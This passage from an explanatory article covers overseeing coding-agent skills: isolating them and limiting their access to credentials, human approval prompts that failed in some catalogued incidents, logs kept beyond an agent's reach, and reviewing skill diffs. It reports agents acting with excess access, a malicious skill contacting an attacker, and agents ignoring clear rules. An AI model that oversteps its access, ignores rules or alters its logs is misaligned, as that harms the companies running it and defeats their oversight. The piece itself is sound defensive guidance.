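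Adversa AI recommends listing the installed skills first, then isolating them and limiting their access to passwords and keys, and only later adding scanners. It catalogued nine public incidents with coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026, which involved legitimate tools with too much access rather than malicious skills. The sample is small and a vendor chose it, but the recommended order makes sense because isolation limits the damage from mistakes as well as attacks.

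### Human approval and logs

A harness can also ask a person for approval before the agent takes a risky step, such as deleting files or sending data outside the company. This can stop an action that is obviously wrong for the task. It works less well when the person is shown a long command they don't understand, or has already approved many harmless requests. In at least three of Adversa AI's nine incidents, the permission system was on but failed.

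Logs help establish what happened after a skill causes harm, though they can't prevent the first instance. After the July case, Zenity Labs advised companies to find out which machines had the skills, search their network records for contact with the attacker, and treat any computer that had run the harmful program as entirely compromised. A company without an inventory or logs would have had trouble following this advice. Logs are only useful if someone looks at them, and they need to be stored where the agent can't change them.

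### What people can learn from the text

A skill is easier to oversee than a fine-tuned model, because people can read it and compare its versions. Suppose the research office changes its code for "refused to answer" from 99 to 999. The comparison would look like this:

```diff
-3. Replace 99 with a blank. It means "refused to answer", except in
-   the `age` column, where it is an age.
+3. Replace 999 with a blank. It means "refused to answer".
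```

Someone who knows the questionnaire can check this change in a minute, even if they can't program. They might also ask whether the skill will still have to clean last year's file, which uses the old code. If the office had fine-tuned a model instead, it could check a change like this only by testing the model.

But reading a skill doesn't show what an agent will do with it. The agent may ignore a clear rule or never open the skill, and the SkillSafetyBench results varied widely with the model and harness. Adversa AI therefore advises companies to record which model they use with each skill, since a skill they approved under one model may be unsafe when a weaker model uses the same files.
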